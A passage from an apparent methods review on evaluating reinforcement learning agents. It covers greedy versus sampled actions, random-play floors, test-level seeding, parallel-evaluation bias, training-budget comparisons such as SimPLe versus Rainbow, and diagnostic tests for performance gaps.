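During training, PPO samples each action from its policy's probabilities. Researchers can test the policy the same way, or they can always take the most probable action, which is called greedy or argmax evaluation. If the policy turns left at a fork with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, sampling takes the agent right on 40% of visits, while greedy evaluation always takes it left.

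In Miner, where the player digs through dirt for diamonds, the networks scored 5.93 when their actions were sampled, about five times the floor. The same networks scored 0.60, about half the floor, under the greedy rule, which always takes the most probable action. All six runs scored above the floor with sampling and below it with the greedy rule.

The likely reason is that a greedy policy that makes a useless move repeats it as long as the image stays the same, while a policy that samples its actions eventually tries something else. This may also explain the low Maze scores of Liu and colleagues' agents.

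*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this failure in a simple task. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. When DQN got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong label at every step. Two variants with the same training performance did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

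They also derived the best policy for an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses. If label a is correct with probability p_a and the agent guesses it with probability π_a, the agent needs 1/π_a guesses on average when a is correct. The expected number of guesses is therefore Σ p_a/π_a, which is smallest when π_a is proportional to √p_a. For two labels with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy guesses them with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and needs 1.8 guesses on average. An agent that always guesses the more likely label never finishes the 20% of episodes in which the other label is correct.

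Keshari also considered whether duplicate actions explained the Miner result. Three of Procgen's 15 actions, for example, move the player left. If a policy gives each of those three a probability of 0.2 and the upward move 0.3, sampling moves left 60% of the time, but the greedy rule always moves up. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing removes this problem, but the scores stayed low, at 0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist. Repetition is therefore the more plausible cause, although the experiment doesn't isolate it.

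Greedy testing sometimes does better than sampling. It won in all six runs of FruitBot, where the player steers through gaps in a series of walls, and in five of six runs of BossFight. In such games a random slip may lower the score more than a repeated mistake does. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a team in a 2020 Procgen competition whose agent got stuck in one place when it took the most probable actions and died early when it sampled them. The team compromised by lowering the softmax temperature, which improved scores in every game. The temperature is a number by which the program divides the network's outputs before turning them into probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5, for example, changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31.

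The two rules give similar scores when a policy puts most of its probability on one action. StarPilot's policies had the lowest entropy of the eight games, and their two scores differ by less than the noise. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) also reports similar results with both rules and attributes this partly to well-trained policies almost always picking the same action, even when sampled.

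There is a good case for sampling PPO's actions during testing, because the sampled policy is the one that training improved. The greedy policy derived from it is a different policy, and testing that one makes most sense if someone intends to use the agent that way. DQN's trained policy is already greedy. Tests of DQN usually follow that policy or, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, add a small rate of random moves, depending on the benchmark.

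An experimenter who uses the same rule for choosing actions with both algorithms may therefore handicap one of them. *Evaluation Helper*, the test function in the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, uses deterministic actions by default. With that setting, PPO agents like those in Miner would seem worse than random. A greedy DQN agent can also get stuck, as one did in the clothing task, and a few random moves might free it. Testing PPO with both deterministic and sampled actions, and DQN with and without a small ε, would show whether the ranking depends on the rule.

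### The random floor

A Heist level gives either 10 points or none, so a score of 2.88 means that the sampled policy completed about 29% of the held-out levels. Random moves completed about 32%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.86 to +0.31 points, so the test can't distinguish these agents from chance, though they could still be modestly better or worse.

On Heist, the agent scores 2.88 when it samples its actions, which is about what random play earns, and the greedy rule lowers its score far below that, to 0.45. Without the random-play score for comparison, the gap might suggest that sampling inflates the result sixfold.

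The random-play floor also affects how to interpret a generalisation gap. When actions were sampled, the Heist agents scored 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on held-out levels, a gap of 1.54. Random play scored 3.54 and 3.15, so about 0.39 of the gap may come from slightly easier training levels or from noise in the floor itself. With greedy action selection the gap is 0.71, but both scores, 1.16 and 0.45, are below chance. In Keshari's longer runs of 25 million steps, the training score rose but the held-out score stayed near the floor.

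Training can make a policy worse than random on new levels. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 Maze levels, its test return fell below that of the initial random policy.

The floor takes minutes to measure, but an agent can beat it and still do worse than a policy that can't see the game. In Dodgeball, the sampled score of 1.09 is clearly above the chance floor of 0.47, but Cobbe and colleagues' masked policy scores about 1.5 without seeing the game. It helps to report both the floor and the masked policy's score.

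### Policy entropy as a warning sign

Experimenters often watch the policy's entropy during training. Entropy is

H = −Σ p_a ln p_a,

summed over the actions. It is 0 when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of ln 15, or 2.71, when all 15 actions are equally likely. According to Unity's *Using Tensorboard*, a guide to the company's training toolkit, entropy should slowly decrease during successful training. High entropy at the end might therefore look like a sign that the agent has learned nothing.

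Keshari checked this interpretation against chance-level play. Six of the eight games ended with an entropy above 2.0, a cut-off chosen for the study. In four of those six (FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball), the sampled policy was clearly better than chance, so the entropy cut-off would have wrongly classed these agents as having learned nothing. BossFight was inconclusive, and only Heist showed no sign of above-chance play. BigFish was also inconclusive, despite its lower entropy.

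Entropy can overstate a policy's indecision because it counts choices between equivalent actions. A policy that always moves left, but divides its probability evenly among three identical left moves, has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. Such choices accounted for between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy. In FruitBot, which has only four distinct actions, merging the equivalent actions in each state lowered the entropy from 2.08 to 0.70. PPO's entropy bonus is also designed to keep entropy high.

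The measured entropy also depends on which states are included. Miner's entropy was 1.73 over the first 1,024 test states and 2.08 over a random sample of all the states visited. High entropy is still a good reason to compare the two action rules and measure the floor. Miner and Heist, the two games in which greedy testing fell significantly below the floor, both had entropy above the 2.0 cut-off.

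### Which levels the test draws

Procgen users choose test levels with two settings, a starting level and a number of levels. These settings fix the set of possible levels, according to the documentation of the reinforcement learning library DI-engine. Procgen then picks a level from that set at random for each episode, so every test uses a different selection unless the experimenter seeds the picks.

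If all levels are equally likely, a test of 128 episodes on 100 levels will include only about 72 of them (100 × (1 − 0.99¹²⁸)), some several times. With an unlimited stream of test levels, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, two unseeded tests will have almost no levels in common.

The draw of test levels can change a conclusion. Keshari compared the two image networks on Heist, using the longer runs, and tested the same weights on three draws of levels. The p-value for the difference in held-out scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 the result would have been significant on some draws but not others. Part of this spread may come from the sampled actions, which also vary between tests.

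Seeding the draws makes a test repeatable, but a single seeded draw can be just as unrepresentative as an unseeded one. Keshari addressed this, including in the main experiment, by averaging each run over three seeded draws of 128 episodes and measuring the floor on the same draws. The three results still count as one run. With a fixed set of 100 levels, an experimenter could also play every level equally often, which removes the chance variation in how often each level is drawn. In either case, the experimenter should choose the seeds before seeing any scores, so that nobody can select the draw that gave p = 0.028.

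### Scores logged during training

Training programs commonly log the average return of recent episodes. With 16 workers and 256 steps per worker between updates, PPO changes its policy every 4,096 steps. If episodes last 250 steps, about 16 finish between updates, so an average over the last 100 episodes combines results from about six versions of the policy and isn't the score of any single checkpoint. The average lags behind the current performance of an improving agent, and it can hide a sudden collapse at the end of training.

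An episode can also start under one version of the policy and finish under another. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* analyses a related effect in short rollouts. Earlier policies help determine the state where a rollout starts, so the rollout's return can differ from what the current policy would earn by itself.

Machado and colleagues recommended running averages as a measure of learning in Atari games, and reported the average score over the last 100 episodes before each of several milestones. This method needs no separate test phase, and unstable algorithms score poorly on it. But it measures how well the agent performs while it learns, so a claim about how the final agent performs on new levels requires testing that agent's saved weights.

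To find out what researchers do in practice, Keshari examined the released test code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025:

| Practice | Codebases |
|---|---|
| Test on held-out levels | 11 of 12 |
| Sample the actions of policy-gradient agents in those tests | 11 of 11 |
| Sample without an explicit choice where the code runs the test | 9 of 11 |
| Report running averages of held-out episodes played during training | 6 of 11 |

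In the six projects with running averages, the agents didn't learn from the held-out episodes. Training scores were measured the same way, so the two sides of the generalisation gap were comparable. But the test scores are averages over a series of policies, not results for the final one. The nine projects with no explicit choice sampled actions because a default setting or the training code did. Sampling may well be the better rule for their agents, but inheriting it makes the effect of the choice easy to overlook.

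Keshari explicitly does not claim that any published number is wrong. The audit covers released code, and researchers may have used other scripts for their papers. Keshari also didn't measure how far the running averages in these projects differ from tests of a fixed checkpoint.

### When short episodes finish first

Parallel testing can bias the score if the test stops after a fixed number of results. For example, suppose an agent solves exactly half of all levels, and each episode either fails after 10 steps or succeeds after 90. If 100 workers start testing it at the same moment, about 50 finish at step 10, all with failures. Stopping after the first 50 results would give a success rate near 0%.

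If the test continues, the workers that failed start new levels, and half of those fail at step 20. By the time the first successes arrive at step 90, the test has collected about 100 failures. The expected results are:

| Test stops after | Failures | Successes | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 results | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 150 results | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 200 results | 125 | 75 | 38% |

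Scoring an agent on the first episodes to finish across parallel environments favors short episodes. *Evaluation*, a page in the Syllabus library's documentation, gives the example of saving the first ten results. If failures end episodes early, a short test like this can badly underrate the agent, though the bias fades as each worker plays more episodes. In a maze, the test can overrate the agent instead, because a success ends the episode early while a failure lasts until time runs out. Two algorithms that solve the same share of levels at different speeds can then get different scores.

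The remedy is to fix the number of episodes per worker in advance. With one episode from each of the 100 workers, the test lasts until step 90 and records about 50 successes and 50 failures. Workers that finish early wait, or play on without adding to the score. Stable-Baselines3 divides test episodes among workers this way to remove the bias. *ReForge* (2026), a study of video-streaming algorithms, uses two episodes in each of 4,096 parallel environments. Keshari also balanced the counts, so this bias shouldn't affect the Procgen scores above.

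*SegDAC* (2025) instead turns off early endings for simulated robots, so every test episode has the same length. This also removes the advantage of short episodes, but the agent must then keep acting after it has succeeded or failed, which may change what the score measures.

### What to specify with a score

Experimenters also have to choose how to combine results across levels. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by its worst result over a set of generated levels. In the paper's game MouseCats, PPO scored 595 by this measure but averaged 3,031. The paper's own method found a program with a minimum of 1,572, which beats PPO's minimum. The paper gives averages only for PPO, so readers can't tell which of the two would do better on average. Adding levels can also lower a minimum but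 never raise it, so a minimum is hard to interpret without the number of levels.

Scoring algorithms by the best of several attempts favours less consistent ones. In the competition that Mohanty and colleagues describe, the final score was the highest of three trials. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so algorithms with more variable scores gain more.

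For others to interpret and repeat a test, its report should give:

- the checkpoint, or the number of episodes and policy updates behind a running average
- the rule for choosing actions on training and held-out levels, including any temperature or rate of random moves
- the set of test levels, the seeds for drawing from it, and the number of draws and episodes
- the random floor on the same levels, for both level sets if the result is a generalisation gap
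- the number of episodes per worker, the time limit, and whether every environment starts the test with a fresh episode
- any difference between the training and test environments, such as a changed time limit
- the method of combining scores across levels and runs, and the statistical tests, chosen before the analysis and corrected for the number of games

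## Doubling the environment steps and other budget controls

In the maze example, the new method solves 60% of held-out mazes and the baseline 40%, perhaps because the baseline needed more training. If both trained for 10 million steps, the simplest check is to train the baseline for 20 million. If it then reaches 60%, the algorithm is capable of solving that many mazes.

If the baseline matches the new method only when given twice as many environment steps, the new method still needed just half the experience. That difference matters a great deal if every step wears out a robot's joints, but much less if a simulator produces thousands of steps a second. An experimenter should give the baseline extra steps to find out whether it can learn the task at all, but keep the steps equal to find out which algorithm learns faster.

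### What a longer run should show

Each explanation for the baseline's low score predicts something different:

| Explanation | Score after doubling the steps |
|---|---|
| Slow learning | Keeps rising |
| A stall or a real limit | Stays flat, or falls |
| Noise | Moves up or down within its interval |

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for simulated four-legged robots, all with PPO. On the W01-TEK robot, nearly every method levelled off within about 100 million of its 300 million steps, and most ended with success rates above 80% on fairly easy random terrain. On the Go1 and Barkour robots, success was still rising after a billion steps, so the ranking of methods holds only for that budget. On Go2 and Spot, success stopped rising early and remained low. Doubling the steps would be informative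 for Go1 and Barkour, but Go2 and Spot probably need some other change.

Long training didn't make the Go2 runs consistent either. Some never learned to walk, and one method's success rates had a standard deviation of 12.7 points across five seeds. More steps can widen the spread between seeds if some runs improve and others don't.

For example, suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the mean of five runs has a standard error of 3.6 points. If the experimenter trains five new runs for 20 million steps and the spread stays the same, the 95% interval for the change in the mean is about ±12 points, so a rise from 40% to 46% would be weak evidence of slow learning. With the same number of steps, the experimenter could instead train ten more runs at the original length, which would cut the standard error of the original score to 2.1 points.

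Continuing the original five runs allows a paired comparison, which is usually more precise. If the five gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval for the average gain is about ±4 points. But the runs still use the same five seeds, so the uncertainty about the algorithm's average performance remains.

### Two learning curves that cross

Assume that the success rates of the two algorithms, in per cent, follow these curves, where t is the number of steps in millions:

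- new method: 64 × (1 − 2^(−t/2.5))
- baseline: 80 × (1 − 2^(−t/10))

The new method halves the gap to its ceiling of 64% every 2.5 million steps. The baseline takes 10 million steps to halve its gap, but its ceiling is 80%.

| Steps | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 48% | 23% |
| 10 million | 60% | 40% |
| 20 million | 64% | 60% |
| 30 million | 64% | 70% |
| 40 million | 64% | 75% |

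At the original budget of 10 million steps, the new method leads the baseline by 20 points. Doubling the steps for both algorithms reduces the lead to about 4 points, and quadrupling them puts the baseline 11 points ahead. The curves cross at about 23 million steps, just past the doubled budget of 20 million.

Doubling only the baseline's steps gives 60% for each algorithm, but the two don't tie at any common budget. This one-sided test is a fair way to refute the claim that the baseline can't reach 60%, since one adequate set of longer runs is enough, but it isn't fair evidence that the two algorithms are equally good.

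The doubled run also shows how fast each algorithm is still improving. Between 10 and 20 million steps, the baseline gained 20 points and the new method gained 4, which suggests the curves will cross. But learning curves don't have to follow a formula, and the baseline could just as well have flattened at 62%.

Such crossings are plausible when the new method is model-based. According to the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learned models tend to speed up learning, but model-free algorithms generally reach higher final scores. The survey attributes this gap to errors in the learned model, because planning with a known, correct model can beat model-free learning even in the long run.

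### When PPO stalls

An algorithm with a flat learning curve may still be able to improve. Beukman and colleagues restarted learning in stalled PPO agents by penalizing policy changes more strongly. More steps with the old settings would not have restarted it.

The experimenters summarise the settings in one number, the data-to-divergence ratio, which is the amount of data used for an update divided by how far the update moves the policy. They calculate this movement using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Doubling the batch or halving the movement doubles the ratio.

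Agents with a low ratio learned quickly but stopped improving early, while those with a high ratio learned so slowly that they ran out of steps before reaching their ceiling. Both can have the same score at a single budget, and training them for longer separates their scores.

The best ratio rose with the training budget, so settings tuned for 10 million steps may stall at 20 million. In the physics tasks of Kinetix, PPO's default setup stopped improving and then got worse. A control that gave PPO extra steps with those settings would have made PPO look less capable than it was.

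If the doubled run is flat, the next step is to repeat it with larger batches or smaller policy changes. Adjusting the learning rate may not be enough, because when the penalty was too weak, no learning rate that Beukman and colleagues tried made up for it. Their analysis covers tasks with frequent rewards, so it may not apply to an agent that is stuck because it has never found the cheese.

### Keeping the longer run comparable

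Doubling the length of a training run can also change what happens in its first half. Some PPO programs lower the learning rate linearly until it reaches zero at the end of training. After 10 million steps, the rate is zero in a 10-million-step run but still half its initial value in a 20-million-step run. The longer run may therefore score lower at that point than the shorter one.

Exploration schedules cause the same problem. If DQN's rate of random moves falls over the first tenth of training, doubling the budget stretches that phase from 1 million steps to 2 million. The agent may then find the cheese because it explored for longer, while the later training added little. Running the doubled budget with both the original and the stretched schedule would show whether the longer exploration or the additional training mattered.

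Reporting the best checkpoint's score also favours longer runs. Suppose a baseline stays at a true success rate of 40%, and the experimenter tests each checkpoint on 100 episodes, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. The best of ten checkpoints will score about 47.5% on average and the best of twenty about 49%, if their errors are independent. The reported score rises although the agent hasn't improved. Reporting the final checkpoint avoids this, as does choosing a checkpoint on one set of levels and testing it on another.

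A change in the number of workers is harder to undo afterwards. Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of Heist, first for 8 million steps and then, in new runs, for 25 million:

| | Shorter runs | Longer runs | Random floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 8 million | 25 million | |
| Workers | 16 | 256 | |
| Rounds of policy updates | about 1,953 | about 381 | |
| Return on training levels | 4.42 | 6.94 | 3.54 |
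| Return on held-out levels | 2.88 | 3.00 | 3.15 |

Each solved level earns 10 points, so the agents' scores correspond to solving about 44% of training levels in the shorter runs and 69% in the longer ones. On held-out levels, the agents still performed at chance. The 95% interval for the difference between the longer runs and the random baseline was −0.73 to +0.44 points.

These results may mean that more training helps the agent memorise Heist levels without helping it on new ones, but the longer runs also had 16 times as many workers, batches 16 times larger, and only a fifth as many rounds of policy updates. Keshari therefore treats the results as a comparison of two configurations, not of two training lengths. Training for 25 million steps with 16 workers, and for 8 million with 256, would separate the effects.

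The held-out result has some outside support. Keshari notes that Cobbe and colleagues' held-out curve for Heist on the easy setting ends near 2 points. Cobbe and colleagues used 64 workers, so poor transfer doesn't seem to depend on using exactly 16 or 256, although the two studies tested their agents differently.

The effect of extra steps also depends on the training set. With 200 fixed levels, going from 8 to 25 million steps raises the average per level from 40,000 steps to 125,000. With an unlimited supply of levels, the agent would use the extra steps on levels it had never seen. Even if the held-out score stays flat when the agent trains on the fixed set, it might still improve with more varied levels.

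### Five budgets that can't all match

Environment steps are only one of the budgets an experimenter can hold equal:

| Budget | What to count |
|---|---|
| Environment steps | Every action taken in the environment, including those used for scoring levels or pretraining |
| Gradient updates | Changes to the weights, and the number of samples behind each |
| Computation | All arithmetic, including training a model and planning with it |
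| Wall-clock time | Hours of training on stated hardware |
| Tuning effort | The number of settings tried, and the length and number of runs for each |

Matching one usually unmatches another, especially when a model-based algorithm does more work per step. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, give a clear example from Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game that generates a new world for each episode. Every agent had 1 million steps. Reward is a percentage of the maximum:

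| Agent | Reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model-free agent, rerun | 47.4% | 26 minutes |
| Improved model-free agent | 55.5% | 15 minutes |
| DreamerV3 (model-based), rerun | 47.2% | 2,100 minutes |
| Best model-based agent | 67.4% | 759 minutes |

With the same number of environment steps, the best model-based agent scored well above the improved model-free agent, but it took about 50 times as long to train. In that time, the model-free agent could have taken about 50 million steps at the same speed. Its score after 1 million steps doesn't show whether it would have caught up.

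The table also shows how much a comparison depends on the strength of the baseline. The best model-based agent leads the earlier model-free agent by 20 points and the improved one by 12. The improved agent even beat the 53.2% that DreamerV3's developers had published for Crafter, the game that Craftax-classic closely copies. Dedieu and colleagues improved the agent by combining a larger network with a memory. The larger network alone made the agent worse, and the improved agent scored only 41.8% without the memory.

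On the full version of Craftax, which is much harder, the model-free agent earned 4.6% of the maximum reward and the model-based one 5.4%. Both had barely started to learn the game after 1 million steps, so this small difference may not predict much about longer training.

### More updates from the same data

An earlier dispute centred on gradient updates. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, an algorithm that learns to predict a game's images and rewards and trains PPO on those predictions. It used only about 100,000 real steps per game, or two hours of play, and outscored a tuned version of Rainbow in 20 of 26 games.

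SimPLe and Rainbow took the same number of real steps but did different amounts of training. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) pointed out in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that SimPLe trained on 15.2 million simulated steps. Rainbow by default draws 32 stored transitions after every fourth step, which comes to 800,000 over 100,000 steps. They made Rainbow update after every step, which raised the total to 3.2 million transitions. They also extended its multi-step targets from 3 rewards to 20 and let it start learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.

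This version of Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It did better in 17 of the 26 games. Rainbow's original settings, which its developers had chosen for 50 million steps, did badly at this small budget.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, trained Rainbow with eight updates per step, 32 times its usual rate. With this change, Rainbow and SimPLe each outscored the other in 13 games. Rainbow finished training within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. In Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its largest efficiency gain, Rainbow scored 25 points to SimPLe's 16.7. The tuned Rainbow in the original comparison had scored 0.1.

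Kielak argues that it is unfair to let a new method make more updates per step while holding the baseline to its default. The problem also affects comparisons between model-free methods. Episodic Backward Update, a variant of DQN that learns from whole episodes in reverse order, had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games, but it won only 14 when DQN updated after every step.

Neither study fully isolates the effect of the number of updates. Kielak also shortened the exploration phase and updated DQN's target network more often. All the games have fixed levels, too. On generated levels, many more updates from the same stored data might mainly help the agent memorise the levels it has visited.

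Tuning may explain part of the original gap. The SimPLe researchers tuned Rainbow on a single game, Pong, with runs of 1 million steps. Among other settings, they chose a wait of 20,000 steps before learning, which is 2% of a 1-million-step run but 20% of a 100,000-step run. Kielak kept this wait and still matched SimPLe, so it can't have been the main handicap.

Even one poorly chosen setting can exaggerate a new method's advantage. A robotics comparison between PPO and a newer algorithm, SAPG, used minibatches of 98,304 steps with 24,576 workers. Beukman and colleagues reran the original code with the simulator's usual minibatch of 16,384 steps and changed nothing else. Both algorithms improved, and the gap between them narrowed.

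### What planning adds on generated levels

Models can still be useful despite the Rainbow results. van Hasselt and colleagues argue that a replay memory already does much of what SimPLe's model does. For an action the agent has already taken, a perfect model would predict the same transition that is stored in the memory, and a learned model with errors can hardly improve on that. A model can be more useful for looking ahead from the current situation, which the memory usually doesn't contain. On generated levels, nearly every situation is missing from the memory.

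Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested this on Procgen with MuZero. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and its own actions, and searches through possible futures before it moves. For comparison, they built a Q-learning agent with the same network, replay strategy and code, but without the model or the search. All agents trained on 500 levels of each game, on the hard setting, for 30 million frames:

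| Agent | Normalised score on held-out levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with an extra prediction task | 0.57 to 0.64 |

The row with the added model is the most useful control. This agent learned to predict what would happen but didn't plan with its predictions, and it still closed nearly two thirds of the gap between Q-learning and MuZero. Most of MuZero's advantage therefore seems to come from what the network learns by making predictions, and a smaller part from planning. Most agents had only three runs per game, so the exact split is uncertain.

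The agents again trained on the same number of frames but used different amounts of computation, because MuZero runs a tree search before each action and repeats the search on stored data to get better training targets. The experiment is good evidence that MuZero learns more from each frame, but it doesn't show which agent would do better with equal computing time.

Two earlier model-free agents did not outscore MuZero, even with nearly seven times as many frames. Prioritized level replay, which trains PPO on selected levels, needed 200 million frames to reach about the same score as the Q-learning agent at 30 million. The best earlier combination of methods, also trained for 200 million frames, scored slightly below MuZero. The comparison is rough because these agents also differed from MuZero in their networks and in how they reused data.

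Anand and colleagues also compared agents that had reached the same return on their training levels, regardless of how many frames each agent needed. The agents trained with extra prediction tasks generally still did better on held-out levels. Matching agents by training return helps separate generalisation from learning speed, which comparisons at equal or doubled steps cannot do alone.

### Steps that don't train the agent

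Some methods use environment steps to decide which levels to train on. *Prioritized Level Replay* scores each level based on how far the agent's returns differed from its value estimates, and revisits high-scoring levels more often. It trains on all the experience it collects, so its steps are directly comparable with PPO's.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a robust version of the method that plays each new level only to score it and trains only on levels it revisits. If it revisits levels half the time, it discards half its data and makes half as many gradient updates. With this setting on a car-racing task, its agents still drove unseen Formula One tracks significantly better than those trained with the original version.

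Comparing methods at equal environment steps gives the robust method less training data, while comparing them at equal gradient updates leaves out the steps it uses only to score levels. Jiang and colleagues used equal gradient updates in their maze experiments, and the robust version did better. With a revisit rate of one half, it would need twice as many environment steps to make the same number of updates. The maze result therefore supports a claim about learning per update, while the racing result also shows an advantage per environment step.

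In the terrain experiments with four-legged robots, every method had the same number of environment steps, including those used to score levels. Methods that kept a store of levels used between a fifth and a quarter of their steps for scoring. One of them, ACCEL, trained the Go1 robot on only 786 million of its 1 billion steps. To train the robot on a full 1 billion steps, ACCEL would need about 1.27 billion in total, if the proportion stayed the same.

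PAIRED, another method in that study, trains a second agent to help find levels on which the main agent does worse than it could. Gilewicz and colleagues didn't count the second agent's steps, so PAIRED simulated twice as many and took almost twice as long. It still wasn't among the best methods on four of the five robots. In Jiang and colleagues' mazes, both versions of level replay overtook PAIRED well before 250 million steps, and PAIRED still hadn't caught up after 3 billion, a budget twelve times as large.

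Other scoring rules differ in whether they add computation or environment steps. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by making a trial update and measuring how much the network's weights change. This adds a little computation but no environment steps, whereas some alternatives have to test the agent repeatedly on the same level. Pretraining should be counted too, including the steps that attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for limiting an agent's side effects, uses before its main training starts.

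## Tests that locate the cause of a gap

Longer training runs can take days, but several other tests reuse existing agents. In Reveron-Fonseca's XLand-MiniGrid study, training the smaller network took about five minutes on a laptop, and retesting all of a run's checkpoints took about one minute. Measuring the random floor is just as quick. Running the quick tests first may make the slower ones unnecessary.

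The table lists seven tests, roughly in order of the resources they require. The baseline is the lower-scoring algorithm. In the maze example, it solved 40% of held-out levels and the new method solved 60%.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retest saved checkpoints of both algorithms on the same levels | The gap shrinks or disappears | Evaluation noise or unequal test levels |
| 2. Compare both scores with the random floor | The baseline is below the floor | An unsuitable rule for choosing actions, or habits that don't transfer |
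| | Both algorithms are near the floor | Neither has learned much that transfers, so the gap means little |
| 3. Tabulate success by level and training seed | Every seed fails the same levels | Hard or unsolvable levels, missing information, or an unrepresentative training set |
| | Each seed fails different levels | Unstable learning or evaluation noise |
| 4. Train on one fixed level, then on 10, 100 and more | The baseline fails even on one level | Poor exploration, bad settings, a bug or a real limit |
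| | It learns one level, but its training score falls as levels are added | Value mismatch, noisy gradients or too little practice per level |
| | It learns many training levels but fails held-out ones | Memorisation |
| 5. Extend training | The baseline keeps improving | Too short a budget |
| | It stays flat | Stalled updates or a real limit |
| 6. Match the workers | The gap narrows | Data collection |
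| 7. Supply information the agent may lack | The baseline catches up | Missing information |

Several causes can contribute to the same gap. If retesting removes 4 of the 20 points, the later tests still have 16 to explain.

### Retesting and the random floor

Retesting can rule out luck in the test episodes as the cause of a gap. When Reveron-Fonseca retested the final checkpoints, the LSTM's average moved from 84.0% to 83.9% and the small network's from 58.9% to 58.7%, so luck in the test episodes did not cause the 25-point gap. But a retest can't detect lucky training seeds, because it uses the same trained weights.

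A statistically clear difference between generalisation gaps can be hard to interpret when scores on new levels are near chance. In Keshari's longer Heist runs, the two image networks' gaps differed by 1.06 points (p = 0.0006). The difference is real, but it is weak evidence about which network generalises better, because neither did measurably better than chance on new levels.

### Success by level and seed

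An average hides which levels an agent fails. In this invented example, two agents with four training seeds each play the same four levels, and both average 50%:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, seed 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent A, seed 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent A, seed 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent A, seed 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
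| Agent B, seed 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent B, seed 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Agent B, seed 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent B, seed 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Agent A fails levels 3 and 4 on every seed. If each seed failed two levels at random, all four seeds would fail the same two only once in 216 cases, so something about those levels probably causes the failures. The levels may require memory that the agent doesn't have or a skill that it never needed in training, or they may have no solution. The failures don't prove that the algorithm can't learn these levels, since all four runs had the same budget and settings.

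Agent B has solved each level on at least one seed, so the algorithm can learn any of them. The pattern suggests unstable learning, where chance events early in training determine which levels a run masters. A single network may still be unable to solve all four levels at once, because learning some of them may interfere with learning the others.

Each percentage should come from several attempts. With one attempt per level, an agent that solves every level half the time would produce a table much like agent B's. With ten attempts, it would score exactly 0% or 100% on a given level only about once in 500 cases.

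Unsolvable levels are unlikely to explain a large gap. If more than 99% of Procgen's levels are solvable, as Cobbe and colleagues believe, a test set of 100 would contain about one unsolvable level at most. If both algorithms play that level, it also lowers their scores equally.

*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) reports results for PPO trained on 200 levels of Ninja for 25 million steps. PPO solved 150 of the levels at least once. A version that also imitated stored demonstrations, one per level, solved 192, so at least 42 of the 50 levels that plain PPO never solved are solvable.

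Counting the levels solved at least once is a lenient measure, though. Random play solved 137 of the levels at some point, although it succeeded in only about 25% of episodes. A success rate for each level gives much more information about what the agent has learned.

Andres and colleagues also list the levels that six runs with demonstrations failed to solve. No run solved Ninja level 59 or 163, which may be impossible or only very hard. All three runs with one kind of demonstration data solved level 36, but none of the three runs with another kind did. An experimenter who saw only the second group could not have distinguished level 36 from level 59. Runs can therefore fail the same level because of something in their shared training data.

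Only one of the six runs ever earned any reward on level 115 of Climber, another Procgen platform game. That run shows that reward can be earned there, which the five failures could not rule out.

A table also shows failures that an average hides. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives results for individual MiniGrid mazes, with five runs per method and 100 test episodes per maze. On one nine-room maze, agents trained with prioritized level replay averaged 88%, with a standard error of 12 points. Essentially the only way to get those two numbers is for four runs to solve nearly every episode and the fifth to solve about 40%, so the experimenter should investigate the fifth run.

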